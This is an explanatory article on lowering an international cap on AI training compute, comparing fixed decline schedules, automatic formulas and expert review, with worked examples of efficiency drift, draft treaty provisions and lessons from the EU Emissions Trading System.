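# Fixed decline schedules and expert review as ways of lowering a cap on AI training compute

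## Why a cap on training compute has to move

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers and campaigners who fear that a sufficiently advanced system could escape human control have proposed such caps since 2023, usually as the central clause of an international treaty. No global cap is known to be in force. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap that is strict at first becomes less strict every year. To keep the cap strict, governments can write a timetable of cuts into the agreement at the start, or they can ask a technical body to recalculate the limit as evidence comes in.

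Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps such as multiplications, used to make a model. Hardware speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

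Two treaties could set the same numerical cap but permit different models, because proposals count training compute differently. Scher and colleagues include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a training run, and they count operations in a 16-bit number format or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) counts 32-bit operations, which leaves open how to treat a run in a shorter format. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) also counts the computation used to prepare the data.

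A reporting threshold is also an amount of training compute, but crossing it only triggers duties such as notification or testing. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the legal research institute LawAI, recommends using a threshold this way, as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats compute as an initial metric, since better data or a new architecture can raise a model's capability without more compute. If a reporting threshold goes out of date, the regulator misses a notification it would have wanted, whereas an outdated cap may let a developer lawfully train the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

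Most advocates of a cap would rather limit capability directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until somebody has trained it, and by then containment may be impossible. A developer can, however, estimate training compute before the run begins, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Scher and colleagues work, gives these reasons for capping compute in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It adapts them from *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The drawback is that compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two changes over time.

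### How a constant cap loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. If efficiency triples, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) give an example in which efficiency roughly triples each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. They add that such gains spread quickly because a developer can use a better training method in the next run, and that AI systems may take over some of the research that produces these gains.

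Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a chosen base year, which makes runs from different years comparable. If the cap stays at C and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the cap allows C × g^t of effective compute after t years. A cap's drift is the effective compute it allows divided by the amount its drafters meant it to allow. For a constant cap that was right in the base year, drift is g^t. Keeping drift at 1 requires lowering the cap to C / g^t.

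This illustrative example assumes that a cap of 10^24 FLOP is meant to hold effective compute at its base-year level and that efficiency triples every year. The table compares a constant cap with one scheduled to fall to a third of its previous level each year. Two of the drafts described below also use 10^24 FLOP, but none of them contains this schedule. Later sections return to the example.

| Years after base year | Efficiency gain | Effective compute allowed by a constant cap | Cap with a threefold cut each year |
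|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 81 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

A constant cap thus loosens tenfold in a little over two years, even if no one amends it and every developer complies. The threefold annual rate may be too low. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, one year would loosen the cap almost as much as four years do in the table. Effective compute is also an imperfect measure. MIRI points out that researchers understand the effect of extra computation far better for the first, large stage of training than for later fine-tuning or for the time a finished model spends working on a question. Even a cap that held effective compute constant could therefore let some dangerous capability through.

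A fixed decline schedule deals with drift in advance. The treaty would print the right-hand column of the table, and the cap would fall on the stated dates whatever happened in research. Companies could plan around the schedule, and no later vote would be needed. The schedule's accuracy depends entirely on the forecast behind it. If it cut the cap to a third each year but efficiency grew fivefold, the effective compute allowed would still rise by two-thirds a year. If efficiency only doubled, the allowance would shrink by a third a year, and the cap would eventually prohibit models that its drafters had been willing to allow.

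Under expert review, a technical body periodically adjusts the cap based on the available evidence. In the example, if the body found a ninefold gain after two years, it would set the cap at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as the schedule. If it found a twentyfold gain, it would set the cap at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a correction that a fixed schedule cannot make. To do this, the body needs good evidence and has to reach a decision. If the rules keep the old cap in place until members agree on a new one, the drift grows with every month of disagreement.

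### What the draft agreements provide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made an early and blunt version of the proposal in a March 2023 essay for *Time*. He argued that governments should cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the coming years to offset more efficient algorithms. He didn't give a starting level or a rate of decline.

Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a specific level later that year. Under his draft treaty, states would prohibit the development and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The text notes that dangerous systems will need less computing power over time, and its summary states that both thresholds will have to come down. A conference of the parties, meeting at least once a year, and eventually an international agency would decide by how much. The agency could also lift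 the prohibition entirely if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes the same starting point of 10^24 FLOP and would also let an international body decide how to update it.

Scher and colleagues would also prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP beforehand, get approval and accept monitoring. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP and anyone could download many of them. A technical body could change all of these numbers, subject to a veto by the leading states, but the article on training sets no timetable for changes.

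MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP partly as a buffer, since it is slightly below the compute used to train some strong 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). At a threefold yearly gain, a developer at the cap would match the effective compute of DeepSeek-V3 after one year and that of gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after its publication, so on its own assumptions most of the buffer could be gone by then. MIRI acknowledges that a future 10^24 model may be much more capable than one of today, and calls the thresholds its current best guess.

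The draft relies instead on a ban on research. Scher and colleagues would prohibit work that makes frontier training more efficient, and above 10^22 FLOP they would allow only techniques from an approved list. They argue that capability grows through both computation and algorithms, so a limit on one leaves progress to continue through the other. If the ban worked, efficiency would stop rising and the cap could stay where it was. This is a coherent alternative to a falling cap, but it would be demanding for inspectors, who would have to police ideas as well as chips. Scher and colleagues do not fully trust the ban, and they want medium-sized runs monitored partly so that the technical body can notice progress made despite it and adjust the thresholds.

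In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect innovation to make any fixed threshold obsolete soon. They propose what they call a low-tech remedy, an expert panel that meets regularly to revise the limit. They mention 10^25 FLOP as the kind of initial ceiling that regulatory proposals cite. A comparison of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists that figure as the earlier paper's prohibition level and gives much higher levels for Aguirre's proposal and for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and co-authors.

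| Proposal | Prohibition above | Licensing, regulation or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no level given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The loosest prohibition sets its threshold a thousand times higher than the strictest, a gap equal to a little over six years of efficiency growth at the threefold yearly rate. Miotti's name is on texts at both ends of this range. Within a few years, movement in the cap would matter as much as its starting level, but negotiators could easily spend all their effort on the starting level.

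Yudkowsky, Miotti, Scher and colleagues, and Al Ramiah and colleagues all expect the cap to change, but none of them gives a timetable. Three of the four leave the decision to a conference, an agency or a panel, and Yudkowsky does not name a procedure. None of the four therefore provides treaty text for a fixed decline schedule, so anyone who prefers that approach has to draft the text themselves.

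### When a threshold should rise

The case for lowering a cap depends on the cap's purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which covers thresholds in AI regulation generally, shows that efficiency gains can support either lowering or raising a threshold. Lowering it at the pace of those gains keeps it tied to a given level of capability. But the same gains let more developers reach that capability, so the falling threshold covers more and more of them. A regulator with limited staff may then prefer to raise the threshold and concentrate on the most capable models. Heim and Koessler call this a regulatory dilemma.

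*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models before release, starts from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and gives two reasons to change it over time. As algorithms improve, models with the capabilities that 10^26 FLOP implied in 2024 will fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Meanwhile, the computation that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so more firms can afford to exceed the threshold and the approval office has more applications to process, which is a reason to raise it.

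Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train the largest models grows four to five times a year. Suppose a government sets both a cap and a reporting threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2024, intending the cap to hold capability constant and the threshold to catch only the largest models. Two years later, the cap should be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the threshold at least 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well over a hundred times higher. A statute that ties both numbers to one adjustment rule will get at least one of them wrong, and regulators' experience with raising reporting thresholds is a poor guide to adjusting a cap.

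Even for a cap, capability is only a stand-in for risk. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall to keep covering models that pose a given level of risk. Defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks may improve in the meantime, for instance, so a capability that was alarming in the base year may become tolerable. MIRI instead aims to prevent superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and assumes that the dangerous level lies somewhere above the best existing models. Since nobody knows how far above, it recommends keeping new models below the present frontier as a precaution. MIRI observes that someone worried mainly about job losses might want a limit so low that no new model ever surpasses the old ones, because even small improvements could then do harm. The running example adopts the simplest of these aims, constant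 effective compute, because it gives a definite standard for judging a schedule or a review.

A falling cap also has to remain enforceable. According to *The Closing Window*, efficiency growth means that the threshold must come down for training on monitored clusters, and also that dangerous training becomes possible on clusters too small to monitor. Lowering the cap solves only the first problem. On Scher and colleagues' hardware assumptions, about 120 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that a hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. By their analysis, satellites can reliably find only data centres with about 10,000 chips or more. Scher and colleagues' solution is to require every cluster of more than sixteen H100s to be in a declared facility. But in the fourth year of the running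 example, when the cap has fallen to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, an undeclared cluster of sixteen chips could exceed it in about nine days, so the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall along with the cap.

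## How a fixed decline schedule works

A fixed decline schedule rests on a starting cap, C0, and a yearly divisor, s. After t years the cap is

C(t) = C0 / s^t

In the running example, C0 is 10^24 FLOP and s is 3. Besides this formula, a treaty article would have to specify how often the cap falls, whether it stops at a floor, when the schedule ends, and what happens to training runs under way on the day of a cut.

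### The terms of a schedule

The starting level is the amount of effective compute the drafters are willing to allow. The divisor is a forecast, and it should equal the factor by which algorithmic efficiency will grow each year. Accepting a higher starting level in return for faster cuts can be a bad trade for negotiators. For the first four and a half years, a cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls fivefold a year stays above one that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year.

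Between cuts the cap is constant, so it loosens as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples smoothly over a year and the cap falls once a year, drift climbs from 1 just after a cut to almost 3 just before the next. Quarterly cuts by a factor of 1.32 produce about the same yearly decline and keep drift below 1.32. Drafters who never want drift to exceed 1 can set the opening cap one step lower, at 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in the example.

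A floor is the level at which the cap stops falling. After about four years and two months, the cap in the example reaches 10^22 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues require approval and monitoring. By then, no training would be both legal and supervised under their rules. Two months later, on their hardware assumptions, a single H100 costing about $30,000 could reach the cap in a hundred days. They warn that if efficiency keeps tripling, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those. A floor spares inspectors from having to enforce a limit they cannot check. But once the cap reaches the floor, drift grows as fast as efficiency does, so the floor in effect determines how long the schedule works.

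The end date matters because the treaty has to specify what happens after the last scheduled cut. If the cap expires, opponents have a reason to wait for that date. If it stays at its final level, it becomes less restrictive as algorithms grow more efficient. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades, and no forecast of algorithmic efficiency extends that far.

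The schedule needs a rule for training runs that are under way when the cap falls. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the Joint Research Centre study, a full training run typically takes two to six months, and developers begin planning the infrastructure three to twelve months before it starts. A run that is lawful when it starts could therefore exceed a lower cap that takes effect before it ends. If the treaty applies the cap in force on the starting date, developers will hurry to begin large runs just before each cut. If it applies the cap in force on the finishing date, they have to plan for a lower cap, but they know in advance what it will be.

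Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must halt it, and only the technical body can let it resume. If the cap were falling and runs begun earlier had no exception, this rule would also halt runs that were lawful until the cap fell. Their separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models would also have to fall. Otherwise, after a little over two years, a developer could lawfully use more compute to improve an old model than to train a new one.

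### How forecast errors grow

Suppose efficiency actually grows by a factor a each year. After t years the cap of C0 / s^t allows C0 × (a/s)^t of effective compute, whereas the drafters meant to allow C0, so:

Drift after t years = (a/s)^t

Drift stays at 1 only if a equals s. The table applies the formula to the running example, with efficiency growing half as fast as forecast, exactly as forecast, and twice as fast.

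| Years | Cap (FLOP) | Effective compute allowed if a = 1.5 | If a = 3 | If a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.25 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |

If the schedule lowers the cap threefold each year but efficiency grows sixfold, after three years the cap allows eight times the intended effective compute. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the cap allows one eighth of the intended amount. Smaller errors take longer to matter. With fourfold growth, drift (the ratio of allowed to intended effective compute) reaches 2 after about two years and five months. If growth varies from year to year, drift after t years is the product of the yearly growth factors divided by s^t, where s is the factor by which the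 schedule lowers the cap each year. One fast year or a one-off jump therefore raises drift, and it stays higher unless slower years follow.

Cautious drafters could choose a divisor at the high end of the forecasts, but the cap would then be harder to enforce and would block more research. With s = 6, the cap would fall to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, which sixteen H100s can perform in three or four days.

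### What a schedule gains and gives up

The strongest reason to prefer a schedule is that the cap keeps falling even when governments stop agreeing. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the executive council initially consists of the United States and China. New council decisions need consensus, and each member can veto changes that the technical body proposes, so a single refusal would keep the cap at 10^24 FLOP. If the same treaty contained a schedule, the cap would continue to fall even if one member refused to amend it. No official could raise the cap, so between signature and the end date a company could lobby only the governments that could amend the treaty.

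A fixed schedule would also let developers plan. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators who review a reporting threshold publish projected ranges ahead of time, so that a change does not catch a developer halfway through a project. A schedule does this for every year it covers. Inspectors can also work out when they will need to find smaller clusters. In the running example, the cluster that could finish a run at the cap in a hundred days shrinks from about 120 H100s at the start to about 40 after one year, 13 after two and 4 after three. Inspectors would know from the start that a sixteen-chip limit on undeclared clusters would be too high before the end of the second year.

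The drawback of a fixed schedule is that it depends on a forecast of efficiency growth. Published estimates, described in the previous section, range from 3 to 60 times a year. At the upper end, a schedule that cuts the cap threefold each year would have a drift of 20 after one year. The schedule also cannot respond to what researchers learn about efficiency or danger after the agreement is signed. Even if tests showed that models at the cap were harmless, or that much smaller ones were dangerous, the next cut would come on the same date and by the same factor.

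A schedule is also hard to combine with the ban on algorithm research that Scher and colleagues propose. If the ban worked completely, a would equal 1 and drift under a threefold schedule would be (1/3)^t. After three years the cap would allow only a twenty-seventh of the intended effective compute, even though no algorithmic progress had loosened it. If algorithms still improved by, say, 30 per cent a year, the right divisor would be 1.3, which would give a cap of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, about twelve times the scheduled figure. Drafters who want both measures therefore have to predict how well the ban will work before anyone has tried to enforce it.

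### Automatic formulas

An automatic formula replaces the fixed divisor with a calculation based on an observed quantity. It still leaves no discretion, but the result can change as that quantity changes. *Training Compute Thresholds* considers a formula that would set a reporting threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. According to the paper, this approach has three weaknesses: developers could not tell in advance where the threshold would be, leading laboratories could influence it by choosing what to disclose, and the formula would not account for efficiency gains that let smaller runs match older, larger ones.

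The attraction for a regulator with limited staff is a steady workload. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed different compute thresholds. They assumed that the computation available for AI grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year, assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts from 1,000 simulations, with the 90 per cent interval for 2028.

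| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

The first two rows are running totals and the third counts new models only. Counting only new models in each case, the medians imply about 22 above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the relative threshold stays at 14 to 16 a year. The absolute figures are probably too low, because they are based on a database from the research organisation Epoch AI that includes only models notable for their cost, use, performance or influence. They are also less certain than the intervals suggest. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026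 that range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

The steady count for the relative threshold also warrants some caution, because it follows largely from how Kumar and Manning built their simulation. They distribute compute according to each model's size relative to the largest. The historical counts they report are less even: 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. These counts are still far steadier than the number of models above any absolute threshold, and may be steady enough for deciding which models to inspect.

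Under a cap the same formula stops working, because the cap determines the largest lawful run. Suppose a treaty limits each year's runs to a tenth of the largest run of the year before. If the largest run in the first year uses 10^24 FLOP and developers train up to the cap every year after that, the cap falls to 10^23, then 10^22, then 10^21. This is a fixed schedule that divides the cap by 10 each year, regardless of algorithmic efficiency.

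Basing the cap on the largest run ever made would cause the opposite problem. No lawful run could beat the old record, so the cap would freeze and then drift like any other constant cap. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that two public models had already passed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, which would put the frozen cap above 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times the level in the running example. If a state broke the treaty with an even larger run, the cap would rise for everyone unless the treaty excluded illegal runs.

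A formula for the cap needs an input that is not determined by compliance with the cap. The obvious candidate is algorithmic efficiency. If G is the measured gain in efficiency since the base year, a cap of C0 / G holds drift at 1, provided the measurement is right. But someone has to choose the tests, run them and defend the results, so the treaty still needs a technical body, though one with less freedom than a body that could choose any cap.

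### The EU Emissions Trading System

The European Union has lowered a cap on greenhouse gas emissions on a schedule since 2013. Under its Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), power plants, factories and some transport companies must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they emit. The cap is the number of allowances the EU issues, and companies can sell spare allowances or keep them for later years. The system is closer to a pure schedule than the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which combines scheduled cuts with expert assessment.

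The EU's emissions trading system first had difficulty setting the starting level of its cap. When trading began in 2005, governments had no reliable emissions data and set the caps from estimates. They issued more allowances than companies needed, and by 2007 the price of an allowance had fallen to zero, according to the European Commission's history of the system. For the 2008–2012 phase, governments had measured emissions to work from, and they lowered the cap.

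In a 2009 directive, the European Union adopted a schedule for lowering its emissions cap from 2013, with the stated aim of giving emissions a predictable path. "Stationary Installations", the chapter of the ETS Directive that governs the cap, sets the yearly cut through a "linear factor" of 1.74 per cent of the average quantity of allowances issued in 2008–2012. According to ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets, the cap was 2,084 million tonnes in 2013 and fell by about 38 million each year to 1,816 million in 2020.

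This schedule subtracts a fixed amount each year, whereas the formula for a compute cap divides by a fixed factor. Subtraction suits a cap meant to reach zero or a definite target, but it cannot track a quantity that grows exponentially, as algorithmic efficiency does. In the running example, the first cut removes 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and a second cut of the same size would take the cap below zero.

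The ETS cap fell as planned, but demand for allowances was lower than the planners had expected. The 2008 financial crisis reduced industrial output and therefore emissions, and companies kept the allowances they no longer needed. The European Commission's *EU ETS emissions estimated down at least 3% in 2013* (2014) puts the surplus at almost 2 billion allowances at the end of 2012 and more than 2.1 billion a year later, slightly more than a whole year's cap. A summary in the European Parliament's *Union greenhouse gas emission trading scheme* (2014) gives a projection of more than 2.6 billion by 2020. The annual cuts to the cap continued throughout but were far too small to restore scarcity.

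The EU first postponed the auction of 900 million allowances. This "back-loading" could not solve the problem, because the allowances were due to return in 2019 and 2020. The European Commission concluded in an impact assessment that it would leave the average structural surplus for 2013–2020, over 1.8 billion, unchanged. In 2014 the Commission judged that a larger linear factor alone would not correct the imbalance and would leave the system exposed to the next sudden fall in demand. It instead proposed an automatic formula, the Market Stability Reserve. EU legislators adopted the reserve in 2015, and it began operating in 2019, more than a decade after the crisis.

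The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out the reserve's rules. Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation. If there are more than 1,096 million, the reserve takes in 24 per cent of them by reducing later auctions. If there are between 833 million and 1,096 million, it takes in the excess over 833 million, and if there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million. Since 2023, allowances held in the reserve beyond 400 million have become invalid. The count for 2024 was 1,148 million, so 276 million went into the reserve. The count for 2025 was 1,023 million, so the intake fell to 190 million.

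Legislators have also changed the schedule itself. The largest revision almost doubled the linear factor from 2024 and added one-off cuts of 90 million allowances in 2024 and 27 million in 2026 (Umweltbundesamt, 2023). The yearly reduction became 84 million allowances, more than twice the original 38 million (DEHSt, *Increasing Climate Protection Ambition*). In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the cuts again after 2030 (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*, 2026). The Parliament and the Council must both agree to that change.

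| Period | Linear reduction factor | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% | original schedule |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | 2018 revision |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | 2023 revision |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% | 2023 revision |
| 2031–2035 | 3.7% | 2026 proposal |
| 2036–2040 | 1.7% | 2026 proposal |

The Commission justifies the slower pace by saying that the present one would bring the cap to zero around 2040, earlier than EU climate law requires. OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* describes the proposal as a response to pressure from industry. Both explanations may be true. Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that the environmental group WWF and other analysts estimate the proposal would allow around 2 billion tonnes of extra emissions. The claim that a schedule leaves nothing to lobby needs qualifying, because companies can lobby the legislature to change the schedule, and they have most reason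 to do so when the cuts start to hurt. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise that was sensible to make later becomes tempting to break.

Still, the ETS supports part of the case for a schedule. Changing the size of the yearly cuts took public legislation, and the existing cuts took effect every year without a vote while the institutions argued. Both completed revisions made the cuts steeper. A treaty cap might be even harder to reopen, because every party would have to agree to the change, but this would make a schedule that was too loose as hard to change as one that was right.

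The Market Stability Reserve is harder to copy. It can run by formula because a central registry records every allowance, which lets the Commission publish the exact number in circulation. No registry could record algorithmic efficiency that precisely. Even with accurate data, the formula's settings are still open to political change. In 2026 the Commission proposed to stop invalidating allowances and to halve the reserve's intake rate to 12 per cent.

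A wrong forecast also has different consequences under a compute cap than in the ETS. In the ETS, the surplus lowered the carbon price, but companies' total emissions still could not exceed the allowances and credits available to them. With a compute cap, a forecast that is too low raises the real limit on capability. The EU could also undo much of its mistake. By the end of 2024 it had invalidated 3.2 billion allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. Cutting a compute cap later would not affect models that developers had already trained. Scher and colleagues point out that once a system exists whose use could cause catastrophic harm, governments have to control that use as well as the training of new systems.

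## How periodic expert review works

Expert review can correct forecast errors that a fixed schedule would leave in place. But because measurement takes time, the data are months old when a new cap takes effect, and the cap then stays constant until the next review while efficiency keeps growing.

### One review cycle

In the running example, the review body stops collecting data at the end of the second year, and the new cap takes effect six months later. This timetable is illustrative, since none of the draft agreements contains one.

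| Step | Months after data date | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | 0 | Compute and test results for models trained so far |
| Estimate efficiency | 0–2 | Ninefold gain since the base year |
| Choose a safety margin | 2–3 | Factor of 2 |
| Propose a cap | 3 | 10^24 / (9 × 2) = 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Seek political approval | 3–4 | Governments accept the proposal |
| Give notice to developers | 4–6 | Developers adjust their plans |
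| Entry into force | 6 | The cap falls to 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

The body needs to know how much compute the developer used for each model it considers as evidence, and how well the model performs. The compute figures are hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on developers' own reports and none has an independent technical means of verifying them. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that developers calculate the figure both from the chips they used and from the size of the model and its training data. Even honest results can differ by up to a factor of two.

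The body then estimates how much less compute developers now need to reach the same capability. Testing this on the largest models is prohibitively expensive, so the Joint Research Centre study raises the possibility of publicly funding ablation studies, in which researchers remove or replace one technique and train the model again. A body administering a strict cap could run these experiments on much smaller models. Under Scher and colleagues' hardware assumptions, 160 H100s could repeat a 10^23 FLOP training run in about a week.

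The safety margin has to cover both errors in the estimate and efficiency gains before the next reset. With a margin of 2, the body sets the cap at half of what its central estimate would justify. The size of the margin is partly a political choice, because a larger margin reduces the risk of a dangerous model but also blocks more harmless ones. Negotiators could therefore fix the margin in the treaty and leave the body to estimate only efficiency.

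A proposal usually has to change several limits together, including those on old models and undeclared clusters discussed above. Koopmanschap and Barten also list proposed speed limits for clusters, 10^19 FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 in *Keep the Future Human*. *Keep the Future Human* also proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which a cluster running at its speed limit would reach in about 116 days. If a review cut the cap to a third and left the speed limit alone, the cluster would reach it in only 39 days, and inspectors would have less time to notice a violation.

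Governments can accept, change or reject the proposal. Once they accept it, developers need notice. The two months' notice in the table is no longer than the shortest full training runs, so many runs would be under way when the cap fell. A longer notice period would make planning easier but delay the cut. Notice could be shorter under Scher and colleagues' draft, which requires inspectors to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in writing. They could refuse any run that would not finish before a planned cut.

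### Procedures in the draft agreements

Miotti sets the clearest dates: the parties to his treaty would meet in Geneva to review the prohibition threshold one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that. Al Ramiah and colleagues want their expert panel to meet regularly but do not give an interval. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body propose new thresholds whenever it saw a need. They would also hold a conference of all parties every three years to review the whole agreement, though they concede that the pace of AI may require a shorter interval. Three years would be far too long if the cap could change only at the conference, since threefold yearly growth would loosen it 27-fold in that time.

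Miotti says little about what evidence the conference would use. His treaty lists third-party audits among the possible safeguards for models in its regulated range, and it would require states to share information on AI capabilities in good faith. But it has no procedure for passing audit results to the conference, so each delegation would probably bring its own experts and figures. The international agency that would later take over the thresholds would also do research on powerful systems, but the treaty only commits states to negotiate about creating it.

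Al Ramiah and colleagues propose calibrating the cap with capability tests. A broad set of tests may be enough to measure efficiency, but they reject tests as the direct trigger for a pause because nobody can test for dangers that nobody has thought of. The panel would lower the cap when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If a model trained with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP matched an older one trained with 10^24, for instance, the panel could divide the cap by four. They want a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise, and they leave the choice of tests to further research. The panel could respond only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

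Scher and colleagues give their technical body the best access to evidence. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit all the training code and data and an estimate of total compute. The body could request copies of the model during training and test the finished model in its own facilities. It would also track better ways of using existing models, since a new prompting method can improve an old model's results without further training. The body would learn from these records what developers can achieve with different amounts of compute.

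However, this evidence shows only how efficient the approved techniques are, because developers in the monitored range may not use any others. A secret project using a better method could be well ahead of anything in the body's records. The monitored range also shrinks as the cap falls. At the worked example's cap of 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP, the top of the range is less than six times the bottom, compared with a hundred times at the start. To keep learning from runs of different sizes, the body would have to lower the monitoring threshold too, and inspect many more small projects.

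The drafts also differ in how a finding becomes a new cap. Miotti's articles on the yearly conferences set no voting rule or deadline for a decision. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to have the power to revise thresholds quickly. Apart from a temporary emergency power, Scher and colleagues' draft sets no time limit for the executive council to approve or veto a change. If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, the technical body could act faster by ordering a pause in a run, or in a whole class of runs, without changing the cap.

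### Regular reviews or a permanent body

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues, compares two forms of expert review for the European Union's reporting threshold, alongside the automatic formula described above. With regular review periods, officials would reassess the threshold once or twice a year after consulting industry and technical experts. This gives them time to weigh technical advances, evidence of risk and the regulator's own capacity. But companies would know the dates and could time their projects and disclosures around them, and the field might change too much between reviews.

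With ongoing assessment, a scientific panel or specialist office would follow the field and adjust the threshold when necessary. It could respond faster and would build up expertise, but it would need substantial staff and firm rules on transparency and accountability. Developers would find planning harder because the threshold could change at any time, and they could still influence the result by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues suggest that either form could include an emergency procedure for breakthroughs and a minimum period between ordinary changes.

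Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer ongoing assessment by a permanent body. Its staff could track the relation between compute and capability over time, whereas a periodic review might miss a trend between reviews. Permanent staff would also understand training methods better than a committee that meets occasionally, and foreign regulators would have a regular partner for sharing information. Erben and colleagues think these benefits probably outweigh the uncertainty for companies. In their summary, they suggest reviews twice a year, with ongoing assessment in between and the option of calling an extra review. The two recommendations are compatible if permanent staff do the analysis and decisions are normally made on known dates.

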